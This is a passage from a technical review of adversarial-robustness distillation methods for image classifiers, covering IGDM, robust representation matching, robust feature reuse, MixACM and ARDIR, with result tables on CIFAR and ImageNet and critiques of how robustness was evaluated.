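Subtracting removes $f(x)$ and leaves $f(x+\delta) - f(x-\delta) \approx 2J\delta$. The change in output thus gives the slope in the direction $\delta$. IGDM compares this change in the two networks:

$$L_{\mathrm{IGDM}} = D\big(f_S(x+\delta) - f_S(x-\delta),\; f_T(x+\delta) - f_T(x-\delta)\big)$$

Lee and colleagues set $\delta$ to the perturbation that the base method, such as ARD or AdaAD, has already computed to attack the image. They add the IGDM loss to the base method's own loss with a weight that grows linearly during training. They measure the difference $D$ with the KL divergence, but found that absolute or squared differences worked almost equally well. IGDM itself needs only the teacher's outputs, and the student can be trained with ordinary backpropagation.

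*Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) used finite differences instead of double backpropagation to estimate a penalty on the size of the input gradient. This made it possible to train robust ImageNet networks in 33 hours on four consumer graphics cards. IGDM later applied a similar idea to the difference between two networks.

IGDM's loss can be zero even when the student's and teacher's gradients differ. In an example with a two-pixel image and single-output networks, the student's gradient is (2, 1) and the teacher's is (3, 0). With $\delta = (0.03, -0.03)$, the student's output changes by 2 × (0.06 − 0.03) = 0.06 between the two points and the teacher's by 2 × 0.09 = 0.18, so the loss is nonzero. With $\delta = (0.03, 0.03)$, both outputs change by 0.18, so the loss is zero.

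Whether the mismatch shows up therefore depends on the attack. In this example, an attack that follows the sign of the student's gradient moves both pixels in the same direction and hides the mismatch. AdaAD's attack maximises the disagreement between the networks, so if the two agree at $x$, it moves the pixels in opposite directions and exposes the mismatch. Lee and colleagues rely on the perturbations changing throughout training, so that a mismatch hidden at one step can appear at another.

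KDIGA compares one combination of the logits across all pixel directions, whereas IGDM compares all the logits along one direction. IGDM would detect the mismatch in the three-class example above, as long as $\delta$ changes the pixel involved.

### IGDM's gains under AutoAttack

The table shows results for a ResNet-18 student on CIFAR-100 at 8/255. The teacher is a WideResNet-28-10 with 38.83% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Cosine similarity measures how closely the two networks' input gradients agree in direction, and equals 1 when the directions are identical.

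| Base method | AutoAttack, base (%) | AutoAttack, with IGDM (%) | Cosine similarity, base | Cosine similarity, with IGDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARD | 24.77 | 28.79 | 0.439 | 0.571 |
| IAD | 25.15 | 27.76 | 0.443 | 0.549 |
| AKD | 25.09 | 28.86 | 0.438 | 0.513 |
| RSLAD | 26.76 | 29.78 | 0.492 | 0.582 |
| AdaAD | 28.06 | 30.32 | 0.567 | 0.643 |

IGDM raised robust accuracy by two to four points with every method, and clean accuracy did not fall. The distance between the gradients also shrank, from 0.107 to 0.086 with AdaAD. IGDM improved adversarial training with only the correct labels from 18.86% to 29.16%, which is more than AdaAD achieved alone. On CIFAR-10, with a different teacher, the five distillation methods gained 0.7 to 2.8 points, and AdaAD rose from 52.79% to 54.02%.

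IGDM can also replace the slowest part of AdaAD, the attack through the teacher. On CIFAR-100, AdaAD took 10.62 minutes per pass through the data. Attacking only the student cut this to 2.26 minutes, but robust accuracy fell to 25.62%. Adding IGDM to this faster version raised robust accuracy to 29.34%, higher than full AdaAD's, and took 3.36 minutes per pass, about a third of full AdaAD's time.

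Matching the teacher's output changes helps the student more than smoothness alone. Lee and colleagues replaced the teacher's changes with zero, which trains the student to give the same output at $x+\delta$ and $x-\delta$. At best, this raised ARD's robust accuracy from 24.77% to 25.98%, and clean accuracy fell by nine points. With the teacher's changes as the target, the student reached 28.79% robust accuracy and kept its clean accuracy. They did not try matching the teacher's outputs at these two points separately, so part of IGDM's gain may come from copying the teacher at one more point.

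There are also reasons to be cautious about the size of the gains. Lee and colleagues tuned IGDM's weight separately for each combination of method, dataset, teacher and student, but kept the published settings for the base methods. In 22 of the 30 ResNet-18 rows in their CIFAR-100 results, accuracy under FGSM is exactly 4.00 points above accuracy under PGD, which independent measurements would hardly ever produce.

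*Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, which has the same first author, compares IGDM with AdaAD again and averages each result over three runs. IGDM did better in every case, by 0.12 to 2.88 points. The smallest gain came with a WideResNet-34-20 teacher and a ResNet-18 student on CIFAR-10, where robust accuracy rose from 52.43% to 52.55%. Lee and colleagues had reported a rise from 52.47% to 53.45% with the same two architectures and the same kind of teacher. IGDM may add very little to AdaAD on CIFAR-10 when the teacher is good.

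IGDM seems to be the most recent gradient-matching method for adversarial distillation, and SAAD builds on it. Li and colleagues compare CGARD, the newest soft-label method, with eight other training methods, but none of these matches gradients, so there is no direct comparison between CGARD and IGDM.

### Does direct gradient matching work?

In an appendix, Lee and colleagues report that matching gradients directly is ineffective. They added the difference between the two networks' computed gradients to ARD and tried 13 weights on CIFAR-100:

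| Method | Clean (%) | AutoAttack (%) | Gradient distance | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARD | 61.51 | 24.77 | 0.142 | 0.439 |
| ARD with direct matching, weight 10 | 61.05 | 25.33 | 0.132 | 0.453 |
| ARD with direct matching, weight 3,000 | 51.30 | 22.85 | 0.104 | 0.441 |
| ARD with IGDM | 61.62 | 28.79 | 0.101 | 0.571 |

The best weight on the gradient-matching term added only about half a percentage point of robust accuracy. Larger weights brought the student's and teacher's gradients closer together but hardly changed the angle between them. A student can reduce the distance by shrinking its gradient, even if the gradient still points in the wrong direction. Lee and colleagues attribute the weak result to the optimisation, arguing that an input gradient is as detailed as the image itself, so matching it is like matching two images pixel by pixel.

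Most of KDIGA's large gains are over distillation without attacks, so they are consistent with this result. Training on attacked images brings the student's gradients closer to the teacher's, which leaves a smaller gap for direct matching to close. In Shao and colleagues' measurements, ARD alone cut the distance from 1.96 to 0.57. Direct matching still added five to seven points to ARD under PGD at 8/255, but that version of ARD gave the correct labels half the weight and had only 20.73% robust accuracy. The benefit nearly disappeared on the stronger ARD baseline that Lee and colleagues used.

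The activation function may be another cause. A ReLU network's logits are piecewise linear, so their input gradient is constant within each piece and jumps between pieces, which makes a loss on the gradient hard to minimise. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* tested this by training networks with a penalty on the gradient's size. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 with ReLU reached 6.82% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, and the same network with GELU, which is smooth, reached 30.00%. With adversarial training, the two differed by only one percentage point.

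The penalty also needed an optimiser that adapts its step sizes and a very low initial learning rate. Lee and colleagues used stochastic gradient descent with momentum, which does not adapt its step sizes, and an initial learning rate of 0.1. ResNet-18 also normally uses ReLU activations. Their direct version may therefore have failed because of its activation function and optimiser.

The measure of difference, $D$, may matter too. Lee and colleagues say they changed only how they obtained the gradients. If so, $D$ is the KL divergence, which is designed for probabilities and ill-suited to gradients with negative entries. The loss of Ganz and colleagues compares only the directions of gradients, so a student cannot reduce it by shrinking its gradient. Adding this loss to adversarial training improved robustness by up to 5.25%.

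A fair test of direct matching would add its loss to ARD without the label term, use a student with smooth activations and measure robust accuracy with AutoAttack. Neither Shao and colleagues nor Lee and colleagues ran this test. For standard ReLU students, the evidence for IGDM is stronger.

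## Matching the last hidden layer: robust representation matching

Vaishnavi and colleagues proposed robust representation matching (RRM) in 2022. It trains the student on clean images to reproduce the activations of the teacher's last hidden layer. Matching input gradients requires either double backpropagation or attacks on the student during training, but RRM requires neither. The method builds on a theory about which patterns in an image make a network easy to attack.

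### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that networks are vulnerable because they use patterns that really do predict the class but that a small perturbation can reverse. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. For two classes, with $y$ equal to $+1$ or $-1$ and $\Delta$ the set of allowed perturbations, a feature is

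$$\text{useful if } \mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big] > 0, \qquad \text{robustly useful if } \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta\in\Delta}\, y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

Suppose one feature has a correlation of 0.8 with the class and another has 0.3, and an attacker can lower $y f(x)$ by 0.5 on every image for either feature. Under attack, the first feature's correlation is still 0.3, so it is robust. The second's falls to −0.2, so on average it favours the wrong class. Ordinary training uses both features because both lower the loss on clean images, but adversarial training penalises use of the second.

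Ilyas and colleagues showed that non-robust features predict the class. They altered each training image slightly so that an ordinary network assigned it to a different class, then relabelled the image with that class. To a person, the images look mislabelled. A new network trained on them still classified the original test images well, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that also predict the class of real images.

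Ilyas and colleagues do not claim that every adversarial example works this way. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses the term "adversarial bugs" for examples that do not directly exploit non-robust features and seem to be blind spots of a particular set of weights.

### A dataset rebuilt from a robust network's features

If non-robust features cause the vulnerability, removing them from the training images should make ordinary training produce a robust network. Ilyas and colleagues tried this by rebuilding every training image $x$ from the last-hidden-layer features $g_T$ of an adversarially trained network:

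$$\min_{x_r}\; \|g_T(x_r) - g_T(x)\|_2$$

The search for $x_r$ starts from another training image, picked without regard to the class of $x$, and changes its pixels by gradient descent until the robust network's features for it match those for $x$. The new image gets the label of $x$. Patterns left over from the starting image are unrelated to this label, so learning them does not help a network predict it.

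An ordinary network trained on the rebuilt images had good clean accuracy and some robustness, even when its architecture differed from the source network's. When Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the images from an ordinary network's features instead, a network trained on them had almost no robustness.

Later tests were much less favourable. Vaishnavi and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on the robust dataset, and its robust accuracy was 21.8% at a Euclidean perturbation limit of 0.5 and 2.3% at 1.0. Tsilivis, Su and Kempe (2022), in *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?*, rebuilt CIFAR-10 from an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and tested four networks at a perturbation limit of 8/255. A small convolutional network had 52.91% accuracy under 20-step PGD and 0.00% under AutoAttack. VGG11 had 34.64% and 0.40% respectively.

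Tsilivis and colleagues traced the difference to gradient masking. The networks were extremely confident on nearly all test images, and their gradients shrank towards zero on the images they classified correctly. The small network kept 52.18% accuracy under AutoPGD with the cross-entropy loss, but none under AutoPGD with the ratio loss. Tsilivis and colleagues had also chosen each network's learning rate by its accuracy under PGD, which favours networks with masked gradients, so their setup may have made the problem worse. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) also found only limited robustness under AutoAttack.

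The dataset passes on some robustness to very small perturbations. A VGG11 trained on the version that Ilyas and colleagues published kept 26.33% accuracy under AutoAttack with perturbations limited to a Euclidean norm of 0.25, but only 6.94% at 0.5.

### RRM's loss and algorithm

A network trained on rebuilt images sees only pixels and labels, and may learn features quite unlike the robust network's. RRM skips the images and makes the robust network's features the training target:

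$$\lambda\, L_{\mathrm{CE}}\big(p_S(x), y\big) + L_R\big(g_S(x),\, g_T(x)\big), \qquad L_R = 1 - \frac{\langle g_S(x),\, g_T(x)\rangle}{\|g_S(x)\|\,\|g_T(x)\|}$$

Here $g_S$ is the student's last hidden layer. The distance $L_R$ is the cosine distance, which is zero when the two feature vectors point in the same direction, whatever their lengths. Each training step has four parts:

1. Take a batch of clean, labelled images and compute both networks' features.
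2. Compute the cosine distance between them for each image.
3. Run the student's last layer, compute the cross-entropy on the correct labels and multiply it by $\lambda$.
4. Backpropagate the sum and update the student's weights. The teacher's weights stay fixed.

The only extra computation over ordinary training is one forward pass through the teacher. The weight $\lambda$ is small, between 0.00005 and 0.005 in the main experiments, but it cannot be zero, because $L_R$ does not depend on the weights of the student's last layer, which comes after the features. Without the label term, that layer would keep its random starting values, and the student's predictions would be random however well its features matched the teacher's.

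The two feature vectors need the same number of entries. On CIFAR-10, VGG11, VGG19 and ResNet-18 all have 512 features, while ResNet-50 has 2,048. Vaishnavi and colleagues therefore add a fully connected layer to the ResNet-50 that reduces its 2,048 features to 512, and match that layer's output. They always shrink the larger vector, whether it belongs to the teacher or the student. On the larger images described below, the teacher is an AlexNet with 4,096 features and one student is a ResNet-50 with 2,048, so the extra layer goes into the teacher. The teacher must then be adversarially trained with that layer in place, which makes it harder to use a robust network that someone else has already trained.

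Vaishnavi and colleagues chose the last hidden layer partly because earlier layers differ more between architectures, and resizing one of them would force changes in every later layer.

### Accuracy on CIFAR-10

The table gives results for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. The attack is AutoPGD with the cross-entropy loss, 50 steps and 10 random restarts, and its perturbations are limited to a Euclidean norm of 1.0.

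| Training of the ResNet-50 | Teacher | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | none | 82.97 | 48.49 |
| Rebuilt dataset | VGG11 | 74.61 | 1.10 |
| Soft labels on clean images | VGG11 | 80.12 | 20.89 |
| Soft labels on clean images | ResNet-18 | 83.72 | 2.83 |
| RRM | VGG11 | 78.53 | 47.24 |
| RRM | ResNet-18 | 80.80 | 46.18 |

Both RRM students came within 2.5 points of adversarial training's robust accuracy, although neither was trained on attacked images. The other two methods failed. The choice between the two teachers affected RRM far less than it affected soft labels. The soft-label figures may understate how well soft labels can work, because they come from the re-test at temperature 30, in which the teachers' training had probably inflated the logits.

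### Comparing the student with its own teacher

Vaishnavi and colleagues mostly compare RRM with adversarial training of the same architecture, but their appendix also includes the data needed to compare each student with its teacher. Each cell below gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy, in per cent. Restricted-ImageNet groups some ImageNet classes into nine broad ones.

| Dataset and limit | Teacher | RRM student | Student architecture, trained adversarially |
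|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel value | VGG11: 76.94 / 44.11 | ResNet-50: 76.17 / 49.30 | 85.50 / 48.38 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel value | ResNet-18: 82.60 / 51.30 | ResNet-50: 80.32 / 48.67 | 85.50 / 48.38 |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean 1.0 | VGG11: 78.81 / 46.08 | ResNet-50: 78.53 / 47.24 | 82.97 / 48.49 |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean 1.0 | ResNet-18: 82.81 / 48.99 | ResNet-50: 80.80 / 46.18 | 82.97 / 48.49 |
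| Restricted-ImageNet, Euclidean 3.0 | AlexNet: 87.67 / 75.24 | ResNet-50: 88.19 / 67.90 | 95.47 / 84.36 |
| Restricted-ImageNet, Euclidean 3.0 | AlexNet: 87.67 / 75.24 | VGG16: 87.86 / 73.30 | 92.40 / 80.91 |

(On CIFAR-10 the teachers faced a slightly weaker attack, with 20 steps and five restarts. For a ResNet-50 measured both ways, the difference was at most 1.2 points.)

No student beat its teacher on both measures, and the students trained from the ResNet-18 were worse on both. The ResNet-50 is larger and slower than the ResNet-18, so someone who already has the robust ResNet-18 would do better to use it directly.

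The same problem is clearer on Restricted-ImageNet. Vaishnavi and colleagues present RRM as a way to move robustness to newer architectures without repeating adversarial training, and people adopt newer architectures largely because they are more accurate. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 had 7.8 points more clean accuracy than the AlexNet teacher and 9.1 points more robustness. A ResNet-50 trained with RRM had half a point more clean accuracy than the teacher and over seven points less robustness, so it gained almost nothing from the newer architecture.

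### How much time RRM saves

Vaishnavi and colleagues report that RRM trains a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 about 58 times as fast as standard adversarial training. These are the times behind that figure, with a limit of 8/255:

| Training | Passes through the data | Seconds per pass | Total minutes | Total with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 150 | 723 | 1,808 | – |
| Fast version of adversarial training | 40 | 289 | 193 | – |
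| Free adversarial training | 96 | 37 | 58 | – |
| RRM, VGG11 teacher | 48 | 38 | 30 | 58 |
| RRM, ResNet-18 teacher | 48 | 40 | 32 | 92 |

With the ResNet-18 teacher, the ratio is 57, the product of three factors. RRM makes 3.1 times fewer passes through the data. Each pass is 7.3 times faster because RRM does not attack the student. The remaining factor of 2.5 comes from faster code, mainly mixed-precision training, which uses 16-bit numbers for part of the arithmetic.

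Only the factor of 7.3 comes from RRM. The fast version of adversarial training uses the same code and a learning-rate schedule that needs only 40 passes. It reached 83.73% clean and 50.47% robust accuracy, both higher than either RRM student achieved. RRM is about six times as fast as this version.

Counting the teacher's training time reduces RRM's advantage further, to 3.3 times the speed of the fast version with a VGG11 teacher and 2.1 times with a ResNet-18 teacher. Free adversarial training takes as long as RRM with the VGG11 teacher and less time than with the ResNet-18 teacher, though it produced a less robust network (45.20%). Vaishnavi and colleagues report an average speedup of 17.5 times over standard adversarial training with the teacher included, but the times in their appendix give 31 times for VGG11 and 20 times for ResNet-18.

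These figures count the teacher's entire training time against a single student. Training ten ResNet-50 students from one ResNet-18 teacher would take about 378 minutes, about a fifth of the 1,928 minutes for ten runs of fast adversarial training. But ten students of the same architecture are rarely useful, and students of other architectures do not all learn equally well.

On Restricted-ImageNet, none of the methods used the faster code. Adversarial training of the ResNet-50 took 253.7 hours. RRM took 13.7 hours, or 46.7 including the time to train the teacher, which is 5.4 times as fast. For VGG16, RRM was six times as fast as adversarial training, again including the teacher.

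### The weight on the labels

On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy hardly changed as $\lambda$ varied by a factor of 200, from 0.00005 to 0.01, so $\lambda$ needs little tuning for robustness. Clean accuracy changed slightly over this range. Robust accuracy fell at higher values of $\lambda$, as it does in soft-label distillation on clean images when the correct labels get more weight.

When $\lambda$ was below 0.00005, both clean and robust accuracy collapsed. Vaishnavi and colleagues suggest that training then concentrates too much on matching the teacher's features. A simpler explanation is that the last layer barely trains. Its gradient comes only from the label term, so with the plain gradient step in their algorithm, its learning rate is effectively multiplied by $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 0.00005$, the initial rate of 0.1 becomes 0.000005 for that layer. If this is the cause, the student's features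 may still be good, and training the last layer afterwards at a normal rate would restore the accuracy. The experiments at a Euclidean limit of 1.0 used $\lambda = 0.00005$, the lowest value that avoided the collapse.

### Failure with simpler students

In the experiments so far, the student was always slower to train than its teacher. Vaishnavi and colleagues also tried the opposite arrangement, with an adversarially trained ResNet-50 as teacher and a Euclidean limit of 1.0 on CIFAR-10:

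| Student | Robust accuracy with RRM (%) | Robust accuracy with adversarial training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| VGG11 | 23.74 | 46.08 |
| VGG19 | 28.03 | 45.52 |
| ResNet-18 | 40.56 | 48.99 |
| ResNet-50 | 47.54 | 48.65 |

On Restricted-ImageNet, an AlexNet taught by a ResNet-50 had 51.72% robust accuracy, compared with 75.24% after adversarial training. Its clean accuracy was also more than nine points lower, at 78.11%.

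Vaishnavi and colleagues conclude that a simple student cannot easily learn a complex teacher's robust features. However, they rank complexity by training time, which is a rough measure. The two weakest students in the table also differ most from the teacher in architecture, so that difference may contribute to their weak results. A general inability to learn robust features cannot explain the weak results, since VGG11 reaches 46.08% with adversarial training, but RRM requires it to learn the ResNet-50's particular features.

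A stronger teacher can also produce a weaker student in soft-label distillation, but there the teacher's confidence seems to matter more than its size. Testing RRM with several teachers of the same architecture would show whether something similar happens with features. Either way, RRM does not suit the usual aim of distilling a large network into a small one, while ARD does work for this.

### Would the robustness survive AutoAttack?

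RRM seems to have no published AutoAttack result. Every robust accuracy that Vaishnavi and colleagues report for it comes from AutoPGD with the cross-entropy loss, one of AutoAttack's four attacks. Under the same attack, a network trained on the rebuilt dataset kept 52.18% accuracy, although its true robust accuracy was zero.

Matching features by cosine distance can also lead to gradient masking, as in defensive distillation, because the distance does not depend on the features' length. Suppose the student's features already point in the same direction as the teacher's, and the resulting logits are (2, 1, 0), with the first class correct. The cross-entropy is about 0.41. If the features become ten times as long, the logits become (20, 10, 0), ignoring the last layer's biases, and the cross-entropy drops to about 0.00005, while the cosine distance stays at zero. Training can therefore lower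 the label term by lengthening the features, and nothing in $L_R$ penalizes this.

A small $\lambda$ slows this growth, so there may not have been much of it. The risk is greater in the tests at 8/255, where $\lambda$ was 0.005, a hundred times as large as in the Euclidean tests. In one of those tests, the VGG11 teacher had 44.11% robust accuracy, while its ResNet-50 student, trained only on clean images, surprisingly had 49.30% under a stronger attack. The larger student may be more robust than its teacher, but partial gradient masking could also produce a five-point lead. On Restricted-ImageNet, Vaishnavi and colleagues used the squared or plain Euclidean distance between features (they write only "ℓ2 loss"), which does limit the features' length, and the students were less robust than their teacher.

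Low clean accuracy also does not show that the robustness is real. The ResNet-18's soft-label student was about as accurate on clean images as an adversarially trained network but had almost no robustness. Vaishnavi and colleagues revealed this by dividing the logits during the attack, and they report no similar check for RRM. Running AutoPGD with the ratio loss on the existing students would be a good first test because it takes little compute.

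### Do features carry more than outputs?

Vaishnavi and colleagues argue that an accurate teacher's outputs are close to the correct labels, so they give the student little additional information. The features contain more. A CIFAR-10 network computes its ten logits from its 512 features as $z = Wg + b$. Because $W$ has ten rows, the features can change in at least 502 independent directions without affecting the logits. A student can therefore match the teacher's outputs with very different features, whereas matching both the features and the last layer guarantees the same outputs.

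The extra information in the teacher's features may also make the student less likely to rely on fragile patterns. Suppose a teacher gives two pictures of cats a probability of 0.99 for "cat". Soft labels set almost the same target for both, and the student can match it using any pattern that distinguishes cats from other animals, including a fragile one. The teacher's features for the two pictures may differ widely, because the cats differ in pose, colour and background. To match these features, the student has to respond to those differences, which it cannot do using a fragile pattern that only indicates the class.

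This does not amount to a guarantee. RRM matches features on clean images only and, like the matching of soft labels or input gradients there, leaves the student unconstrained around them. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, writes down the loss that would close this gap:

$$\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\|g_S(x') - g_T(x)\|_2^2$$

RRM covers only the case $x' = x$. De Palma's method, CC-DIST, approximates the maximum with attacks on the student and with interval bounds, so it lacks RRM's time savings. De Palma also found that CC-DIST works only if the teacher is robust, which supports the assumption that a robust network's features contain something an ordinary network's do not.

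There is evidence that matching outputs can also transfer a good deal of robustness. In *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks*, Seguin, Ndirango and colleagues (2021) distilled an adversarially trained ResNet-18 into another ResNet-18 on clean CIFAR-10 images. They minimized the sum of absolute differences between the logits, which worked better than matching softened probabilities. The student reached 30.4% robust accuracy, compared with the teacher's 41.5%. They measured both under AutoPGD with the cross-entropy loss and then with the ratio loss, so inflated logits cannot explain the result.

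Seguin and colleagues then altered the teacher's logits to find out which mattered. The three highest logits for each image were enough for almost 80% of the student's robustness. When they kept only the highest and shuffled the rest, robust accuracy fell to 13.3%. Correcting the teacher's mistakes on the training images reduced it further, to 0.1%, so most of the remaining robustness came from those mistakes. Teachers trained for up to 100 passes over the data transferred robustness well, while later versions were still robust but could not transfer it. By then they had become confident on the training images, so their outputs resembled plain labels. This fits the argument for matching features, but it also suggests that a less confident teacher could remove much of the advantage of doing so.

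Vaishnavi, Eykholt and Rahmati followed their work on RRM with *Accelerating Certified Robustness Training via Knowledge Transfer* (2022), which matches outputs instead of the last hidden layer. They add random noise to each image and train the student to give the noisy copy the same probabilities as the teacher does. The finished classifier uses randomised smoothing, which allows a proof that its decision cannot change within a certain Euclidean distance. For all three student architectures on CIFAR-10, the average distance was larger than after direct training with the best existing method, for example 0.558 instead of 0.516 for a ResNeXt. Outputs were sufficient here, presumably because the student saw the teacher's outputs around each image and not just at the image itself, so the inputs on which the student copies the teacher may matter as much as the layer it copies.

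The comparison between RRM and soft labels cannot separate these explanations, because the two methods also differed in the teacher's training temperature and the number of passes. A cleaner experiment would use one robust teacher, trained at temperature 1, and give identical students different targets on the same clean images: the teacher's probabilities, its logits, all 512 features, or ten random combinations of those features. Each student's last layer would be trained separately, and its robustness measured with AutoAttack. If ten random combinations worked as well as all 512 features, the amount of information could not be the reason for RRM's lead. If the logits worked as well as the features, the weakness of soft labels would come from the softmax, which hides most differences between images once the teacher is confident.

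## Reusing robust features and matching inner layers

In RRM, the student learns robust features from scratch. It could instead start as a copy of the robust network and keep that network's features. It could also match the teacher at several layers, or match the teacher's features while under attack.

### Keeping a robust network's features

In *Adversarially robust transfer learning*, Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019) first looked for the part of a network that makes it robust. They split adversarially trained WideResNets into 17 blocks, reset the last few to random values and retrained only those on clean images. Robust accuracy held up when they retrained just the final blocks, but fell suddenly when they retrained more. They concluded that robustness comes mainly from the features that the final layers receive.

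The simplest way to reuse these features is to freeze them and train a new last layer $W$ on clean, labelled images from another task:

$$\min_W\; L_{\mathrm{CE}}\big(W g_T(x),\, y\big)$$

A CIFAR-10 classifier using frozen features from a robust CIFAR-100 network had 72.05% clean accuracy and 17.70% accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255. Its clean accuracy was 15 points lower than with adversarial training on CIFAR-10, and its robust accuracy was 28 points lower. Frozen features from an ordinary CIFAR-100 network gave 83.05% clean accuracy and no robustness.

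Features learned on ImageNet work better on clean images. A robust ImageNet ResNet-50 with a new last layer reached 88.33% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 but only 22.66% under PGD at 5/255. Adversarial training of the same architecture on CIFAR-10 gave 53.11% under that attack. Freezing the features is most useful when the new task has few images. With very few per class, the frozen ImageNet features had higher clean and robust accuracy than both adversarial training from scratch and adversarial fine-tuning. With more images, adversarial fine-tuning was more robust, though it took about three times as long.

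Shafahi and colleagues also tried training several new layers on top of the frozen features. With five hidden layers on an ordinary ImageNet network, accuracy on CIFAR-100 under PGD rose from 0% to 6.61%, although nothing in the training should have produced robustness. An attack on the logits brought accuracy back to 0%, so the gain was gradient masking. The classifiers built on robust features stayed robust under the logit attack.

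### Fine-tuning with a penalty on changed features

Fine-tuning the whole network improves clean accuracy but can destroy the robust features. Shafahi and colleagues therefore penalise the distance between the current features $g(x)$ and the original ones:

$$L_{\mathrm{CE}}\big(p(x), y\big) + \lambda\,\|g(x) - g_T(x)\|_2$$

This loss resembles RRM's, but its penalty also depends on the length of the feature vector, and the network starts with the teacher's weights. For the first half of training, only the last layer changes. Shafahi and colleagues compute $g_T(x)$ once for every image and store it, which saves time but rules out random crops and flips, because these change the features noticeably.

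The weight $\lambda$ controls the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. These are the results for moving a robust CIFAR-100 network to CIFAR-10:

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | 20-step PGD at 8/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| $\lambda = 0.0000001$ | 89.07 | 0.61 |
| $\lambda = 0.001$ | 86.15 | 4.70 |
| $\lambda = 0.0025$ | 81.90 | 15.42 |
| $\lambda = 0.005$ | 79.35 | 17.61 |
| $\lambda = 0.1$ | 73.39 | 18.62 |
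| Frozen features | 72.05 | 17.70 |

At $\lambda = 0.005$, fine-tuning gave seven points higher clean accuracy than frozen features, with almost the same robustness. When the penalty was very weak, the robustness disappeared. Even at the best setting, the network was far less robust than one trained adversarially on CIFAR-10. IGAM later transferred much more robustness between tasks than training a new last layer did.

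The penalty can also improve a robust network on its own dataset. Fine-tuning a robust CIFAR-100 network on clean CIFAR-100 images raised its clean accuracy from 59.87% to 61.38% and its accuracy under PGD from 22.76% to 23.95%. Under the logit attack, the gain in robust accuracy was only 0.24 points. All these tests used 20-step attacks and predate AutoAttack.

### MixACM: matching channels at several depths

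MixACM, a method by Awais and colleagues, trains a new student to match the teacher at several layers, without generating adversarial examples. Each layer of a convolutional network has channels, and each channel is a grid of activations that shows where a certain pattern occurs in the image. Awais and colleagues build on earlier findings that adversarial examples activate channels that clean images of the same class rarely activate, and that adversarial training suppresses this. They want the student to learn which channels a robust network uses for each image.

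They group the layers into blocks and take the largest activation in each channel at the end of each block. The result is a list $a_i$ with one number per channel, which they call an activated channel map. They scale each list to length 1 and compare the two networks block by block:

$$L_{\mathrm{ACM}} = \sum_i \big\|\hat a_{S,i} - \hat a_{T,i}\big\|_2^2, \qquad \hat a = a/\|a\|_2$$

Suppose the teacher's three channels have maxima of 6, 3 and 2. A student with maxima of 3, 1.5 and 1 has zero loss, because the loss depends only on their proportions. A student with maxima of 2, 3 and 6 has a loss of about 0.65. The squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is twice their cosine distance, so this loss applies RRM's distance to channel maxima at several depths.

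MixACM pairs each student block with the teacher block in the same position. If two paired blocks have different numbers of channels, it shortens or lengthens one block's list by pooling, which takes the maximum over neighbouring entries. A trained layer could do the resizing instead, but pooling is the default.

The training images are mixtures of two clean images, a technique called mixup. A mixture might be 70% of a cat picture and 30% of a dog picture, with a label of 0.7 for "cat" and 0.3 for "dog". The full loss adds the cross-entropy on these labels and the usual soft-label term:

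$$(1-\alpha)\,L_{\mathrm{mix}} + \alpha\,t^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_T^{t}\,\|\,p_S^{t}\big) + 5000\,L_{\mathrm{ACM}}, \qquad \alpha = 0.95,\; t = 10$$

Awais and colleagues justify the mixtures with a theorem that bounds the loss under attack by the loss on mixed images. It covers only two classes and needs further assumptions, so the experiments are better evidence. These are the results for a WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

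| Training | Clean (%) | 100-step PGD (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 87.14 | 47.04 | 44.04 |
| TRADES | 84.92 | 56.43 | 53.08 |
| Soft labels only | 89.38 | 0.21 | 0 |
| MixACM without mixup | 91.17 | 49.53 | 47.38 |
| MixACM | 90.76 | 56.65 | 53.93 |

MixACM matched TRADES under AutoAttack and had almost six points higher clean accuracy, though unlike TRADES it needed an adversarially trained teacher. Gradient masking cannot explain this result. Few methods that train without attacks have done as well under AutoAttack, although Sarkar and colleagues' extension of IGAM did slightly better.

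Training on the correct labels reduced robustness much less here than in soft-label distillation on clean images. Without the soft-label term, the student learned only from labels and channel maps, yet it kept 52.29% accuracy under PGD. The large weight on the channel maps probably stops the student from using fragile patterns that would otherwise help it fit the labels.

MixACM fails when the student is much smaller than the teacher. A student with 12% of the teacher's parameters had 36.95% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 48.11% after adversarial training. A student with 0.2% of the parameters had 1.15% accuracy, compared with 38.85% after adversarial training. RRM also did badly with simpler students, so neither method is a good way to compress a robust network.

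The method also works across tasks if the soft-label term is left out. A CIFAR-100 student whose teacher was adversarially trained on small ImageNet images had 65.69% clean accuracy and 24.14% accuracy under 20-step PGD, both higher than with adversarial training. Awais and colleagues tested this student only with PGD and FGSM.

### ARDIR: inner layers under attack

Combining feature matching with adversarial training gives up the saving in time but may give a more robust student. ARDIR, by Takahashi, Yamada and colleagues (2022), in *ARDIR*, adds a feature term to ARD:

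$$(1-\beta)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_T^{t}(x)\,\|\,p_S^{t}(x')\big) + \beta\,\|\xi_S(x') - \xi_T(x)\|_2$$

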